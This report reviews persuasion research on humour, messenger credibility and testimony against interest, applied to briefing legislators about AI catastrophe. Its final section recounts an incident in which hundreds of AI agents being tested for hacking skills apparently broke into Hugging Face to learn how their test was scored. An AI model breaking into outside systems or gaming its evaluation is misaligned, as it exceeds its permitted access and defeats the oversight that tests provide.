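To get a joke, a listener has to notice that something doesn't fit and work out why. This leaves less mental effort for thinking of objections, and a listener who is enjoying the joke may not want to pick it apart. But the listener may also decide that the speaker was only joking and ignore the message, an effect researchers call message discounting.

Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne found signs of both effects in 2007. In their first study, 212 undergraduates read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the monologue funnier tended to like Maher more, follow the text more closely and argue with it less, but they were also more likely to discount it. In the second study, 204 undergraduates read funny or serious versions of a message based on Chris Rock's comedy. The funny versions led to more discounting than the serious ones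 and were no more persuasive at first, but a week later they were more persuasive than they had been at first.

Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, pooled 89 studies of humour and found no support for a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive after a delay. One explanation for sleeper effects is that people remember what a message said but forget why they dismissed it. The finding doesn't support an advocate's hope that a legislator who dismissed a warning because of a bad joke in a briefing will find it more persuasive by the time of the vote.

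Their averages, which they report as correlations (r), also show where humour helps most:

| Outcome | Correlation (r) | Approximate effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion overall | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Knowledge | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Attitudes | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Intention to act | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Humour's overall effect is similar to the average of 0.29 for fear appeals. Humour improves learning much more than it strengthens intentions to act, so a joke might help a legislator understand how an AI system could escape control without making them much more likely to sponsor a bill.

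Walter and colleagues also found that persuasion rose with the intensity of the humour up to a point and then fell. Jokes related to the subject worked better with people who were highly involved in it. A committee member who has spent months on an AI bill might therefore respond better to a joke about AI than to one about the coffee.

These averages hide large differences between audiences. Nicholas Carcioppolo, who studies persuasion in health campaigns, grouped people by how receptive they were to funny messages. The University of Miami's *Understanding the many uses of humor* (2026) summarises the conclusion as "It depends on the audience." The order of the joke and the risk may matter too. In an experiment with advertisements for COVID-19 vaccination, putting the joke first reduced reactance among people with low trust in science, while people with high trust reacted better when the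 risk came first. An advocate might therefore open with a joke for a legislator who is suspicious of scientists and with the risk for one who isn't, although a single experiment on vaccine advertisements is weak evidence for this.

It is also hard to know how much of any result is due to the humour. In *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, Miczo and Zhao reviewed 47 articles and found that most experiments compared something funny with something that wasn't. A comedy sketch may do better than a news report because it is shorter, simpler or better acted.

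### Comedy about climate change

Chris Skurka and colleagues compared humour with fear in *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals* (2018). They randomly assigned young adults to watch a frightening, funny or informational video about climate change, or an unrelated one. The funny video was a satirical weather report. Both the frightening and funny videos made people more willing to take part in activism, such as contacting elected officials, but only the frightening one directly increased how risky people thought climate change was.

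This suggested that humour could get people to act without making them more worried. But when the team repeated the experiment with the same videos and a similar sample, neither the frightening nor the funny video had its original effect (*Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, 2022). The researchers suggest that findings about a fast-changing issue may be hard to reproduce, which would apply even more to AI.

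One recurring pattern was that the funny video increased perceived risk among participants aged 18 to 21, but not among those who were slightly older. Members of the US House of Representatives must be at least 25, so this finding is little help to someone preparing testimony.

The type of humour may also matter. Becker and Anderson, in *Using humor to engage the public on climate change* (2019), showed each of 141 American students one of three two-minute videos. One was a one-sided satire from the satirical publisher The Onion that mocked only people who deny climate change. In it, a fake scientist complained about how much work it takes to keep up the global warming hoax. In another, the Weather Channel gently mocked people on both sides. The control group watched a news report about an accident on a Ferris wheel.

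Students who saw The Onion's video said they had thought harder about it, averaging 3.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.75 for the Weather Channel's video. They also scored higher on counterarguing, at 3.01 against 2.60, but this may not mean that they resisted the message. The questions asked whether they disagreed with the speaker, who was pretending that climate change was a hoax, so students who understood the satire may have disagreed with him.

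Becker and Anderson write in their abstract that viewers quickly discounted the two-sided video, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. The video scored 3.38 for discounting, against 3.04 for The Onion's, and the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Becker and Anderson acknowledge that the videos also differed in tone and complexity, so the number of sides may not explain the difference in scores. They measured how students processed the videos, but not whether the videos changed the students' views on climate change.

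Becker and Anderson cite other experiments in which satire strengthened belief in global warming, particularly among people who had little interest in it or thought it unimportant. If the same is true of AI, humour could be most useful for reaching legislators who would otherwise ignore the subject. But climate satirists could assume their audience had heard the scientific consensus many times and would recognise a parody of someone denying it. Few legislators know the arguments about AI well enough for a parody of them to work.

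### The zombie apocalypse

In May 2011, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a blog post on how to survive a zombie apocalypse. The agency reasoned that anyone ready for zombies would also be ready for a hurricane or a pandemic. The post recommended assembling an emergency kit and making a plan. Silver explains in *Going Viral* (2012), a CDC presentation on the campaign, that the agency wanted to use the popularity of zombies in books and films to raise awareness.

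The National Communication Association's *Zombies Attract Viewers, But Do They Prompt Behavior Change?* (2015) reports that traffic to the CDC's zombie blog rose from about 80 page views an hour to 30,000, with more than 2.3 million views in a week. The CDC later produced zombie posters, lesson plans and a novella.

In *CDC's Use of Social Media and Humor in a Risk Campaign* (2015), Julia Fraustino and Liang Ma tested whether the joke also made people prepare. According to Newswise (2015), they randomly assigned 232 college students to read either the zombie message or a serious version, which was the same text with natural disasters in place of zombies. Each version was presented as a blog post or a newsletter. Students who read about zombies were less likely to say that they would get a kit, make a plan, be prepared or look for more information. The format made no difference.

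Fraustino and Ma conclude that joking about a disaster makes it seem less important. Another explanation is that the serious version described real dangers. Students who read about hurricanes had a reason to buy a torch and bottled water, while those who read about zombies first had to work out that the advice was about hurricanes. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so the zombie post may still have been better than no message.

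For the CDC, the extra attention could easily have outweighed the weaker effect on each reader. With its usual traffic, the blog would have received about 13,000 views that week. If a serious post had led to one emergency plan for every ten views, it would have produced about 1,300 plans. The zombie post would have matched that with only one plan for every 1,700 views.

An advocate briefing legislators can't make the same trade, because the US Congress has only 535 voting members and a joke can't multiply that audience by 170. A joke might get more of them to open an email, but a legislator who has agreed to a meeting is already paying attention, and the advocate then needs them to take the danger seriously.

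The experiment is also a reason to be careful with science fiction. Advocates might mention the *Terminator* films because they are well known and a killer robot is easier to picture than a system pursuing the wrong goal. But a legislator, like the CDC's readers, would then have to separate a real warning from a fictional monster. This may be harder with AI, because most people accept that hurricanes happen, while many doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe. None of the experiments described here tested a joke or a science-fiction reference about AI catastrophe, so this is a guess based on an experiment about a different danger.

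### What joking does to the speaker's credibility

Humour can make a scientist seem less trustworthy. Yeo, Freiling and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Use of Aggressive Satirical Humor on Perceptions of Trustworthiness*, had 723 people listen to a scientist talking about renewable energy. Some heard gentle satire, some heard harsh satire, and a control group heard none. Those who heard satire found the scientist more aggressive, and people who perceived more aggression trusted the scientist less.

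Jokes that aren't aggressive can also damage an organisation's credibility. In January 2025, researchers showed 798 American adults social media posts from an invented government wildlife agency. Everyone read the same information about climate change, wildfires or wild animals, but half of them read a joke first. The jokes lowered the agency's average ratings on a seven-point scale by 0.37 points for expertise and 0.35 for trustworthiness (d of about 0.25 for each). They didn't make the agency more likeable. Readers felt the jokes were out of character for a government agency, and those who saw the climate change joke also tended to find it an unpleasant surprise. People in a pilot study had rated that joke the least funny of the three.

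The experiment closest to AI warnings had a less clear result. In *Wit meets wisdom*, Frank, Cacciatore and colleagues (2025) showed 2,212 Americans a Twitter conversation that began with a cartoon about self-driving cars, posted by a fictional scientist, Dr Jamie Devon. One version was serious, and the others used satire, a machine that behaved like a person, or both. People who found the conversation funnier also found Devon more likeable and considered the conversation a more legitimate source of scientific information. Frank and colleagues conclude that scientists can improve how the public sees them by being funny.

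The figures suggest that the jokes did not help Devon on average. Amusement raised ratings, but among equally amused people, those who had seen a joke rated both Devon and the conversation lower than those who had seen the serious version. When these two effects are combined, the joke versions scored lower than the serious one on seven-point scales, by 0.04 to 0.07 points for Devon's likeability and 0.05 to 0.17 points for the conversation's legitimacy, depending on the joke. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

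One reason may be that the jokes weren't very funny. On a seven-point scale of humour, the serious version of the conversation averaged about 4.3 and the funniest about 4.8. Funnier jokes might have helped Devon more, but advocates can't count on being funnier than cartoons researchers chose for the purpose. The data also come from October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and the conversation mentioned job losses but not catastrophe.

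When a joke does work, the audience may pay less attention to who is telling it. *Humor can increase perceived communicator effectiveness regardless of race, gender, and expertise* reports an experiment in which speakers were introduced as either scientists or comedians. How much their credentials mattered depended on how funny people found them. Frank and colleagues warn that an amusing person can therefore gain influence in a debate they know little about. For AI, that could be a campaigner who exaggerates the danger or a commentator who laughs it off.

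### Hearings, funding meetings and ridicule

People who watch satire expect jokes and have usually chosen to hear them. Members of a committee expect witnesses at a formal hearing to be serious, so a joke is more likely to seem out of character, as it did for the wildlife agency. If a witness says that everyone might die and then gets a laugh, listeners also have reason to wonder whether the witness believes it. People don't usually joke about a danger to their own children while asking someone to prevent it.

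A hearing also produces a transcript and video clips, which many people will see out of context. Irony is especially risky here because, as Becker and Anderson note, some people take it literally even from a comedian. If a witness drily remarks that human extinction would at least solve the housing shortage, the remark could be quoted as a policy view.

Funding meetings are usually more private and less formal, and a programme officer who likes an applicant may be more willing to hear a strange argument. But the officer often has to justify the grant in writing to colleagues who weren't there. A joke will probably not appear in that document, and if the applicant joked instead of explaining the argument, the officer will have little to write.

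Self-deprecating jokes are probably the safest. The scientist who mentions having teenagers hasn't insulted anyone. Satire about people who dismiss the danger may please those who already believe in it, but in a legislature it may also mock people who will vote on the issue. Yeo and colleagues' results suggest that even gentle satire can seem aggressive, and a sceptical legislator who feels mocked has a personal reason to distrust the speaker.

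Humour can also be aimed at the person giving the warning. In the 2021 film *Don't Look Up*, this happens to two astronomers who go on television to warn that a comet will destroy the Earth and find that the presenters want to keep the conversation light. The film invites its audience to laugh at the presenters and politicians, but a real audience may laugh at the astronomers. A commentator who makes a warning about AI sound silly doesn't need to show that it is wrong. The experiments described here tested jokes by the messenger or satire aimed at people who reject the message, so they don't measure how being ridiculed affects a messenger's credibility.

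Ridicule could also discourage legislators who privately find a warning plausible, because they would expect to be ridiculed too if they supported the cause. This may be one reason ControlAI found its first ten parliamentary signatures the hardest to get. A hundred legislators from several parties are harder to mock than one who signs alone. An advocate worried about ridicule may therefore gain more from recruiting a few respected colleagues than from preparing a witty reply.

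## Which messengers are believed about climate and pandemics?

Few legislators can check a climate model or a vaccine trial themselves, and probably fewer can assess an argument about superintelligence, but they can ask why someone is making the claim. A solar company's interests are enough to explain why its head warns about global warming, whereas the same warning from the head of a coal company is harder to attribute to self-interest.

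Researchers have tested messages from unexpected speakers about climate change and COVID-19, mostly on American adults recruited online. They usually measured beliefs and intentions, and seldom asked how much participants trusted the speaker. None of these experiments tested how legislators or funders respond. The speaker's political party often had a large effect, so the results may not apply well to AI catastrophe if the parties haven't taken clear sides on it.

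### How listeners infer a motive

*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes an experiment by the psychologists Eagly, Wood and Chaiken about a small town whose main company had to change how it disposed of waste. Rapid changes could cause the company financial problems, while gradual ones could permanently pollute a river. Participants started out neutral and then received a campaign speech in favour of protecting the river. The speaker was a lawyer running for mayor, with past ties to either industry or environmental groups. The speech was addressed either to company workers or to a mixture of environmentalists and people whose businesses depended on tourism.

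These details gave participants two possible reasons to doubt the speech. The lawyer's background might have produced a one-sided view, which the researchers called knowledge bias. Or the lawyer might have known the facts but told the audience what it wanted to hear, which they called reporting bias. The speech was more persuasive when it went against the lawyer's background or the audience's wishes.

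The explanation draws on two principles from the psychologist Harold Kelley. The first, discounting, is that listeners treat a statement as weaker evidence if the speaker's interests or loyalties would have led them to say it anyway. The second, augmentation, is that listeners give a statement more weight if it runs against those interests, because the facts are then the most plausible reason for making it.

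A lawyer who said what the audience wanted to hear seemed insincere. A lawyer with an environmental background seemed sincere but was less persuasive, because participants thought that background had distorted the lawyer's view of the facts. A legislator may therefore believe that a career campaigner is sincere without being convinced that the campaigner is right about the danger.

The penalty for taking an expected position may be small. Wood cites a 1968 experiment by Koeske and Crano in which speakers who did so lost a little credibility but were as persuasive as speakers the listeners knew nothing about. Wood also notes that speakers who took unexpected positions didn't always have an advantage in earlier studies, perhaps because some participants had no clear expectation of what the speaker would say. A legislator who doesn't know that a witness used to argue the opposite won't be impressed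 by the change of position.

### A worked example

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability after new evidence, shows why testimony against interest can be so powerful. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the river is in serious danger. For each speaker, the listener estimates the probability that the speaker would give a warning if the danger were real, and the probability if it weren't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the listener's original odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

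| Who warns about the river | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New belief, starting from 50% | New belief, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental campaigner | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 54% | 6% |
| Independent engineer | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 17% |
| Company's former lawyer | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% | 30% |

A warning from the former lawyer raises the odds from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of 89 percent. The lawyer is the least likely of the three to speak up about a real danger, but almost never raises a false alarm. The campaigner would warn about nearly any real danger and most imaginary ones, so the listener learns very little from the warning, even if the campaigner is honest.

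The campaigner can reassure people much more effectively. A campaigner would call the river safe 5 percent of the time if it were in danger and 20 percent of the time if it weren't, so hearing this would cut the listener's estimate of the chance that it's in danger from 50 to 20 percent.

The last column is closer to the situation of someone warning about AI extinction. A listener who begins at 5 percent would reach only 30 percent after hearing the most convincing speaker. A legislator at 30 percent could reasonably support research into the danger while thinking the speaker is probably wrong.

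The advantage also shrinks if the listener suspects another motive. If the listener thinks the lawyer wants votes from the tourist trade, the chance of a false alarm might rise from 5 to 25 percent. The likelihood ratio would drop to 1.6, and a listener who began at 50 percent would end at 62 percent. Legislators can usually think of a motive like publicity or a grudge for anyone, including people who resign from AI companies.

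### Republicans who accept climate science

In the United States, a Republican politician who endorses climate science is speaking against the party's usual position. Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, tested whether this makes the endorsement more persuasive. They describe the study in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). After a pilot with 970 people, they gave 1,338 people an article in which a Republican politician disputed the scientific consensus. Some participants read only the article, while others also read a correction attributed to either climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

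The scientists' correction made people moderately more likely to accept that there was a consensus. But Republicans and independents responded most to the Republican correction, especially when asked whether climate change was serious. On that question, the Republican correction was up to 15 percent more effective than the scientists' correction. The Democratic correction had little effect.

Both Republicans and Democrats agreed more with climate science when the correction came from a Republican than when it came from a Democrat. Republicans might have responded out of party loyalty, without considering what the speaker risked, but loyalty can't explain the Democrats' response. Testimony against interest can explain it. Benegal and Scruggs point out that such statements can hurt the speaker. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost a primary election in 2010 after calling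 for action on climate change.

Inglis later appeared in online advertisements that Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested on voters. According to The Journalist's Resource, the campaign ran for a month in the summer of 2019 in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. The other speakers were Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian; Ron Keys, a retired air force general; and Jerry Taylor, the Republican head of a think tank. Each spoke from personal experience. Keys, for example, talked about military bases at risk from rising seas.

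Goldberg and colleagues randomly chose which postcodes received the advertisements and surveyed 1,600 people afterwards, half of them in those areas. People in the chosen areas received about seven videos on average.

| Belief | Republicans without the advertisements | Republicans with the advertisements | Democrats without the advertisements | Democrats with the advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
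| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 87% | 93% |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% | 76% | 85% |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | not reported | not reported |

The survey included 540 Republicans. If half were in each group, a gap of less than about eight percentage points could easily be due to chance, so the first result is uncertain and the third is much stronger. The trial is especially valuable because people saw the videos among everything else on Facebook and YouTube, including material that contradicted the videos. But it measured beliefs soon after the campaign, and nobody knows how long the changes lasted.

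The study also can't show how much the speakers contributed. The control group saw no advertisements, so the facts themselves might have persuaded people no matter who presented them. Democrats' belief in global warming and its human causes rose by nearly as much as Republicans' did, even though the researchers chose the speakers to appeal to Republicans. To separate the speakers' effect from that of the facts, the researchers would have needed a second set of videos with the same script and less carefully chosen speakers.

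Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, varied the speaker while keeping the message the same. They gave each of 1,850 Americans one of two appeals for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, one warning of floods, droughts and wildfires and the other warning that climate change could cause migration and war. They attributed each appeal to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no named source.

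People were more likely to see climate change as a national security threat when the message came from military leaders, whichever appeal they read. This is mildly encouraging for advocates who can recruit a retired general, because it suggests the general doesn't have to talk only about war. But military messengers did not increase support for renewable energy laws. People may trust generals to identify a threat without trusting their advice on energy policy.

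Attributing the environmental appeal to Republican leaders made Republicans more likely to see climate change as an environmental threat and to believe that scientists agree about its cause. Attributing it to Democratic leaders made them more likely to call human-caused climate change a hoax. Legislators may first ask who else supports a briefing, and the wrong supporters could do more damage than anything in the text.

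Some of these results may be due to chance. Each version of the appeal went to only about 185 people, and Bolsen and colleagues compared eight combinations of appeal and named source with the unattributed versions on seven questions. That makes 56 comparisons for the whole sample, and about three would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. They report at least nine that did, so some of the effects are probably real, but it's hard to know which ones.

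### How much do scientists help?

In the same experiment, attributing the environmental appeal to climate scientists made it no more persuasive than leaving it unattributed. Attributing the national security appeal to scientists made people less likely to believe that climate change was happening, that scientists agreed about it, or that laws promoting renewable energy were a good idea.

The Conversation's *Climate scientists may not be the best communicators of climate threats* reports that among Democrats, naming climate scientists reduced belief in a scientific consensus for both appeals. People may have thought the scientists were straying outside their expertise, but that wouldn't explain why Democrats would react against climate scientists talking about the environment, so this result may well be due to chance.

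A general distrust of scientists is an unlikely explanation. Cologna (2025) led a survey of 68 countries that found moderately high trust in scientists and no widespread distrust. However, the survey didn't distinguish between scientific fields. According to *Preregistration* (2026), the published plan for a large American trial, people consistently trust climate scientists less than scientists in general. Even where average trust is high, an advocate could still struggle if the few people who distrust scientists include the chair of an important committee.

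Listeners may treat scientists as less neutral once they start recommending policies. In the 68-country survey, about half of respondents agreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, and about a fifth disagreed. But people who approve of advocacy in principle may still distrust a scientist who advocates a policy they dislike. A listener who opposes a carbon tax can attribute a scientist's warning to the scientist's support for the tax, much as participants in the river experiment attributed the lawyer's speech to past loyalties.

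In *Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland tested recommendations on 1,915 Americans. Messages that told people to change their own behaviour made them less willing to act, whether the message came from a climate scientist or an unnamed source. Choosing a better messenger may therefore not persuade people to follow a recommendation they resent. According to the published plan for the American trial, messages calling for changes in behaviour or policy also reduced trust in climate scientists.

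Research on fear suggests that a frightening message should come with a workable remedy, but the remedy also gives listeners a reason to suspect the messenger's motives. People warning about AI might avoid this problem by having a scientist explain the danger and a legislator from the listener's own party present the bill. They might also offer several remedies, including some that suit the listener's politics. Bolsen and colleagues cite experiments in which conservatives became more willing to accept climate science when messages emphasised free-market solutions. Neither approach has been tested on warnings of AI catastrophe.

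A messenger's private conduct can also give listeners a reason to doubt a warning. Suppose a climate researcher urges people to fly less but flies to a conference every month. The flights don't affect whether the science is correct, but a listener may take them as evidence that the researcher isn't very worried. As in the river example, the warning is then weaker evidence, because the listener thinks the researcher would issue it even without believing it. A warning from a researcher who has given up flying would be stronger evidence, although a sceptic could still attribute it to zeal.

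Another way to use scientists as messengers is to report what nearly all of them think. Researchers told 10,527 people in 27 countries that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. This considerably reduced misperceptions of the consensus (d = 0.47) but only slightly increased belief in climate change (d between 0.06 and 0.10). Its effect on worry was even less clear (d = 0.05), and it didn't directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no difference.

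An effect of 0.47 means that the average person who saw the message estimated the consensus more accurately than about 68 percent of those who didn't see it. But the message had just told them the answer, so they may simply have remembered the figure or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand*, a preprint on this objection, argues that the messages do correct misperceptions. Even so, the much smaller effect on people's own beliefs is a better guide to how a similar message might affect a sceptical legislator.

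The message worked better on right-leaning people and those with low trust in climate scientists, because they tended to have larger misperceptions for the figure to correct.

Citing a scientific consensus may also add little to stating the facts. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) tested corrections about the threat from COVID-19, the threat from climate change and the effectiveness of vaccines, and found that those citing a consensus were never more effective than ordinary ones. In the experiment reported in *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change*, messages that politicised the science undermined a statement about the consensus for nearly all partisans. A consensus is persuasive partly because many people seem to have reached the same conclusion independently, so a critic who suggests that they share a political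 motive can make their agreement count for little more than one scientist's opinion.

Advocates don't have a figure like 97 percent for AI extinction, since AI researchers disagree widely about how likely it is.

### Party leaders and vaccines

In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Pink and colleagues tested party leaders as messengers about COVID-19 vaccines. They showed 1,480 Republicans endorsements from prominent Republicans, endorsements from prominent Democrats, or a neutral message. The Republican endorsements included video of a speech by Donald Trump. Unvaccinated Republicans who saw the Republican endorsements reported vaccination intentions 5.7 percent higher than those of the neutral group and 7.0 percent higher than those of the group that saw Democrats.

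The Democratic endorsements also did some harm. Republicans who saw them were less likely to say they would encourage others to get vaccinated.

Pink and colleagues found that the effect went along with a stronger belief that Republican politicians wanted people like the participants to get vaccinated. The endorsement may therefore have worked mainly as what political scientists call a party cue, a signal of what the party wants, rather than as testimony against interest that gave people new evidence about the vaccine. A party cue can change behaviour quickly, but the change could be reversed just as quickly if the leader changed position.

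*Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) compared a Trump endorsement with expert advice. Focus groups had suggested leaving politics out and having a public health expert present five facts. But among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters, those who watched Trump's video were 85 percent more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they would get vaccinated. Because the expert's video contained facts and Trump's contained political claims, the experiment did not separate the effect of the messenger from that of the message.

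A much larger project found that endorsements can easily backfire. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, reported ten experiments with 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022. Some tested a single line stating that a particular person had endorsed the vaccine. Others tested official guidance or facts. The table gives some of the average effects:

| Message | Who received it | Effect |
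|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a vaccine | All adults, October 2020 | Intention to vaccinate fell by 9.2 points |
| Anthony Fauci, a senior government scientist, endorses a vaccine | All adults, October 2020 | Intention to vaccinate rose by 5.5 points |
| Joe Biden endorses the vaccine | Unvaccinated adults, spring 2021 | Intention to vaccinate fell by 9.7 points |
| Barack Obama endorses the vaccine | Unvaccinated adults, spring 2021 | Intention to vaccinate fell by 10.9 points |
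| Health officials recommend masks only for unvaccinated people | All adults, June 2021 | Support for this policy rose by 6.0 points |
| Health officials recommend masks for everyone | All adults, September 2021 | Support for this policy rose by 1.5 points |
| Facts about a likely winter surge and the benefits of boosters | Vaccinated adults without a booster, late 2022 | Intention to get a booster rose by more than 8 points |

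Trump's endorsement in 2020 made strong Republicans somewhat more willing to get a COVID-19 vaccine and Democrats much less willing. Fauci's endorsement increased willingness by similar amounts in both parties. When the message named both men, the effects roughly cancelled out.

More strangely, endorsements from Biden and Obama seemed to put off unvaccinated Democrats as well as Republicans. By the spring of 2021, people keen to follow Democratic leaders had often been vaccinated already, so the Democrats who remained unvaccinated were an unusual group. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that they may have taken any endorsement as a bad sign about the vaccine, perhaps because they wondered why a good vaccine needed a president to promote it.

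Timing may also explain why studies of Trump as a messenger disagree. In a sample of unvaccinated people from April 2021, *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy?* found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. Earlier studies with more positive results were done in the summer of 2020, when the vaccine was still hypothetical and most people had not made up their minds. If AI follows the same course, party leaders will be most influential early, before voters and legislators have publicly committed to a position.

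### A Trump clip on YouTube

Almost all of these studies asked people what they intended to do, but Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured vaccinations. They made a 27-second advertisement from Fox News interviews in which Trump recommended the vaccine, and in October 2021 they spent almost $100,000 showing it on YouTube. It appeared 11.6 million times and reached about six million people. They randomly chose the counties from those with low vaccination rates, to compare vaccinations in counties with and without the campaign.

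Their best estimate is that the campaign led to 103 extra vaccinations in the average county. Across all 1,014 counties that received it, this comes to about 104,000 vaccinations, or roughly one for every dollar spent. Using another researcher's estimate of how many vaccinations it took to prevent a death, they calculate that the campaign saved 839 lives.

These figures are very uncertain. A conventional 95 percent range for the average county runs from about 50 fewer vaccinations to about 260 more. Larsen and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which checks only for an increase, and even then chance alone would produce an effect this large about 10 percent of the time. The result was weaker still when they measured the share of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight.

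The central estimate also looks too high. It implies that about one in 58 people who saw the advertisement got vaccinated because of it, although many viewers must have been vaccinated already and only about 12 percent of viewers in the average county watched to the end. Larsen and colleagues note that advertisements usually have tiny effects on behaviour. The true effect could be much smaller and still justify the cost, because the campaign was so cheap.

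Counties with less support for Trump responded more strongly to the advertisement than those with the most support. If it had worked only through loyalty to Trump, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps the most committed supporters had already heard him recommend the vaccine and rejected the advice, or less committed ones were easier to persuade. Like Goldberg's climate trial, the campaign had no version in which someone else gave the same advice, so it doesn't show that Trump was the reason for any increase.

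### Is the messenger more important than the message?

Changing what a climate message says usually makes a small difference. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested the ten most-cited messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects hardly varied by party.

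By comparison, the effects of party leaders look large. Endorsements shifted vaccination intentions by around 10 points in Baxter-King's experiments, although mostly in the wrong direction, and Benegal and Scruggs found an advantage of up to 15 percent for Republican corrections. But the 15 percent is the largest difference from a fairly small experiment, so it is probably an overestimate. The climate megastudy gives another reason for caution, because its initial attempt to replicate three highly cited strategies found limited evidence that they worked.

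The choice of messenger therefore seems to carry both more risk and more potential benefit than the choice of wording. Facts and official guidance about COVID-19 sometimes had no effect, but otherwise they moved Republicans and Democrats in the same direction by similar amounts. A famous politician could win over one party and lose the other. A group that needs votes from both may do better with a less exciting messenger whom neither side dislikes.

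The distinction isn't clean, though. The facts about boosters in Baxter-King's experiment came with a mention of doctors, researchers and the national health agency, so the "information" had messengers too. A legislator who receives an unsigned AI briefing will probably also ask who wrote it.

The choice of messenger seems to matter least when people already agree or resent being told what to do. In Bolsen's experiment, Democrats were already so worried about climate change that changing the source seldom affected their responses. Participants in Palm and colleagues' study disliked advice to change their behaviour, whatever its source. Similarly, a general's warning is probably unnecessary for a legislator who already supports AI regulation and may not persuade one who objects to any new regulation.

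Better evidence on trust may come from the American trial, which plans to test 20 short interventions against neutral texts about neckties, baseball and dancing. Its organisers chose the interventions from more than 100 proposals and had collected no data when they registered the plan on April 15, 2026. They will measure whether people see climate scientists as competent, honest, well-meaning and open, then follow up on the five most successful interventions a week later. Participants can also donate part of their payment to a scientific society, which is a harder test of trust than a rating on a slider.

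Two of the interventions use testimony against interest or something close to it. In one, Bob Inglis and a television meteorologist explain why they stopped doubting climate science. The other, printed in the trial's *Questionnaire*, points out that insurance companies use climate scientists' projections to set their prices and lose money if the projections are wrong. Insurers act on these projections even though they have no obvious reason to flatter climate scientists.

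Legislators are used to asking who gains from a proposal, so they might respond to such messengers more strongly than the public does. They are also more exposed to party cues, since their leaders can reward or punish them for their votes. If a party leader endorsed a warning about AI, many members might support a bill without believing the warning any more than before. That could satisfy an advocate who wanted only the bill, but the support might last only as long as the leader's interest.

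## Who is believed when the warning is about AI?

In 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies repeatedly asked governments to restrain their industry. Many American politicians took this for salesmanship or an attempt to hurt competitors, though a request that seems to go against the speaker's interests should be more believable. Employees who spoke out seemed to get a better hearing in Congress, but they spoke a few weeks after AI agents had broken into another company's systems, so it is hard to tell whether legislators were responding to the people or to the incident.

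The direct tests of messengers also have gaps. One set of focus groups compared executives' warnings with the story of that break-in. A much larger experiment compared scientists with journalists as messengers, but about AI's energy use rather than catastrophe.

### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the political message-testing firm held in late July and in August 2026. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listening to a script turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

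In the first round, the script said that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the two rounds, details came out about a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

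For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with this story. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that dangers that had sounded speculative in July now seemed real, and that the new script worked with both conservatives and liberals.

An incident is easier to believe than a warning, because listeners don't have to trust an executive's judgment about the future. But they still have to decide what the incident shows. Cheating on a test doesn't show that agents could kill everyone, and a sceptical legislator could accept every detail of the break-in and conclude only that OpenAI needs better computer security.

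These results are suggestive at best. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part or how far their ratings moved. If each group had ten members, each round included about 40 people. Participants also hear one another, so one horrified person can affect how the others react.

The firm also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also acknowledged that AI risk can sound like science fiction, and participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator* in reply. Admitting the resemblance may have made people less dismissive, whether or not they heard about the break-in. To separate these explanations, Engagious would have had to randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in what supported the warning. The results also don't show whether a general or a former employee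 would have made the warning as convincing as the incident did.

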